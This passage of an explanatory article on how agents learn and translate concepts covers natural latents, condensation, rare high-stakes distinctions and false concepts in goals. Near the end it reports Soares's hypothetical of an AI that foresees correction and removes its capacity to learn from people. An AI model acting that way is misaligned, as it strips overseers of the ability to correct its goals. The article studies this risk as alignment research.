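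The main theorem is that, when Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so his variable must capture whatever they have in common. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it can be worked out from either observation, so it is part of what they have in common and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable is guaranteed to follow from his only if each observation alone determines it.

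The theorem still gives a bound when these conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Someone who knows the second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

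For the lonely owner, which concept can be a natural latent depends on the observations the robot uses. Suppose X₁ is what its camera sees and X₂ is what its microphone hears. From either one, the robot can tell whether the room contains a person or a lifelike recording of one, so that broad concept can be a natural latent. The distinction between a person and a recording can't be, because the robot can't detect it with either sensor. If X₁ came from a heat sensor and X₂ from a pressure sensor in the floor, the robot could tell from either one whether the visitor was alive, and the narrower concept of a living person could be a natural latent. The theorem guarantees that a natural latent will translate, whether or not it is what the owner cares about.

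Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observation alone and accounts for all the dependence between the two. The guarantee also assumes that the two agents make identical predictions, a weakness Wentworth and Lorell had raised earlier in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). An agent usually expands its ontology because some of its old predictions were wrong. The guarantee can still cover parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly, but it is much less secure if the old and new predictions agree only approximately.

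### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, applies to whole systems of concepts. It starts with a set of given variables, which Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, suggests thinking of as questions that someone may need to answer. Demski compares the concepts to notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Keeping shared information in one place and unrelated information apart reduces this total, whereas ordinary compression would mix all the answers together to save space.

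*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two equally likely words on that topic. The topic carries 1 bit, and each word carries 1 more bit once the topic is known. The table shows how many bits someone must read to answer different questions.

| Question | Each word stored separately | Topic stored once, tagged for all three words | Topic tagged only for words 2 and 3 |
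|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The middle system is a perfect condensation because it always reaches the theoretical minimum, which is the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat's main theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same given variables. Any concept in one system forms a group with all the broader concepts whose tags include its own. The matching group in the other system determines every concept in this group, and the reverse is also true. An approximate version covers systems that come close to the minimum. Two agents that organise the same questions well should therefore be able to translate each other's concepts.

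Demski points out that a perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, and its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. Eisenstat's own survey, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), calls for less artificial examples and more widely applicable conditions. The strongest current version works best when concepts differ clearly in scale, which may not be true of a tree and one of its large branches.

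The theory also doesn't include a method for finding good concepts. Kirchner used its score to compare methods that extract features from small language models. On artificial data with known concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the score of the true concepts. But when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, the autoencoder split it into features for individual words, and an older method scored better. Kirchner did not test the theorem's central prediction, that two systems with good scores will contain matching concepts.

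Condensation keeps only what helps to answer the given questions. If those questions don't include "Is the visitor alive?", and the answer doesn't affect any of the others, two agents can agree on all their concepts and both lack the concept of being alive. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) suggests that better versions of the theory might rest on a better account of practical relevance. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* makes a related point about information theory in general.

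According to that 2026 survey, information theory can describe what a set of concepts preserves, but not how the concepts relate to one another or combine in reasoning. A compressed representation should keep the distinctions that matter for behaviour, and which ones matter depends on the agent's goals.

### When a distinction matters but predicts little

The criteria for whether a new variable improves predictions can reject one that matters a great deal. Suppose a fire breaks out on one step in 1,000. The robot hears voices from two rooms, one with a living person in it and the other with a recording, and has time to reach only one. Knowing which voice is recorded would help it predict which room someone will come out of, which would reduce its surprisal by 1 bit on that step but would not improve its predictions on the other 999.

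After 1,000 steps, one extra parameter takes about ½ log₂ 1,000, or 5 bits, to encode. The distinction has shortened the encoding of the data by only 1 bit, so the robot rejects it. At this rate, the reduction would not offset the extra parameter until about step 6,300, after six fires. Yet all the value at stake in each fire depends on the robot going to the right room. Feature reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because a rare reward of a million may take no more bits to encode than a rare reward of one.

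One remedy is to multiply the surprisal on each step by the stakes. If the fire counted 100 times, the distinction would save 100 bits, far more than its parameter takes to encode. But the weighting adds no evidence beyond that one fire, and it would also magnify any accidental pattern in it, so a robot might conclude that living people are always in the room on the left.

It is safer to measure the evidence in bits and consider the stakes only when making the decision. The robot is 4 bits short, which means odds of 16 to 1 against the distinction. Suppose saving the person is worth 10,000 points, and a robot without the distinction picks the wrong room half the time, losing an average of 5 points per step. If keeping a useless distinction loses 0.01 points per step, missing a real one is 500 times as bad, so the robot should keep the distinction despite the odds.

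This calculation needs a utility function, which may be what the robot is trying to learn. If the robot believes that recordings are worth as much as people, its choice of room makes no difference, so the distinction between recordings and people has no practical value and the robot can drop it. It will then have trouble learning that it was wrong. When the owner objects to a recording but not to a visitor, the robot sees different reactions to what it represents as the same state, and may treat them as noise.

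The robot can partly escape this circle by averaging over the utility functions it considers possible. Even if it gives a probability of only 20 per cent to the function that values people alone, missing the distinction is on average 100 times as bad as keeping a useless variable, which outweighs odds of 16 to 1. But the robot can remain uncertain about which function is right only while its model can express the distinction. It should therefore keep a provisional variable, or at least the original sensor records, until it finds out whether people care about the distinction.

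### When an agent pursues a false concept

Keeping more variables raises the opposite risk, that a false concept will become part of the agent's goal. Soares retells a parable about a program that learned to recognise photographs of tanks hidden in woods. It did well even on photographs held back from training. But the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Used only for prediction, it would have been useless on new photographs, but an agent with the same concept in its utility function would try to make the world darker.

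A small error in a learned goal can have a large effect once the agent acts on it. Suppose visitors usually came when the hall lamp was on, and the robot has learned to give 9 points to a visitor and 1 point to each lit lamp. At most one lamp was lit in its training data, so the points for lamps never changed a score by more than 1. If the robot can now either invite a neighbour or light 40 lamps, it will light the lamps. An agent that optimises a false concept seeks out situations where that concept and the real one differ most.

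Soares describes a more serious case, in which a system learns from examples of happy and suffering people. If no example includes a machine that imitates happiness, the system may conclude that anything human-shaped that appears happy is valuable, and build large numbers of such machines. New training data could correct the mistake. But the system might foresee that the correction would lead to fewer of the machines it values, and remove the part of itself that learns from people. A passive predictor has no such reason to resist correction, so false concepts are more dangerous in an agent's goals than in its predictions.

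An agent can use a new variable for prediction immediately and wait for people's approval before valuing it. The robot that learned features from hand-guided traces similarly gave each new feature an initial weight of zero. But a zero weight is not always safe, because an optimiser will often push variables its objective omits to extreme values, even when people care about those variables, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns in a passage Soares quotes. Until the owner has said whether a new variable matters, the robot can keep its weight at zero and avoid moving the variable far outside its usual range.
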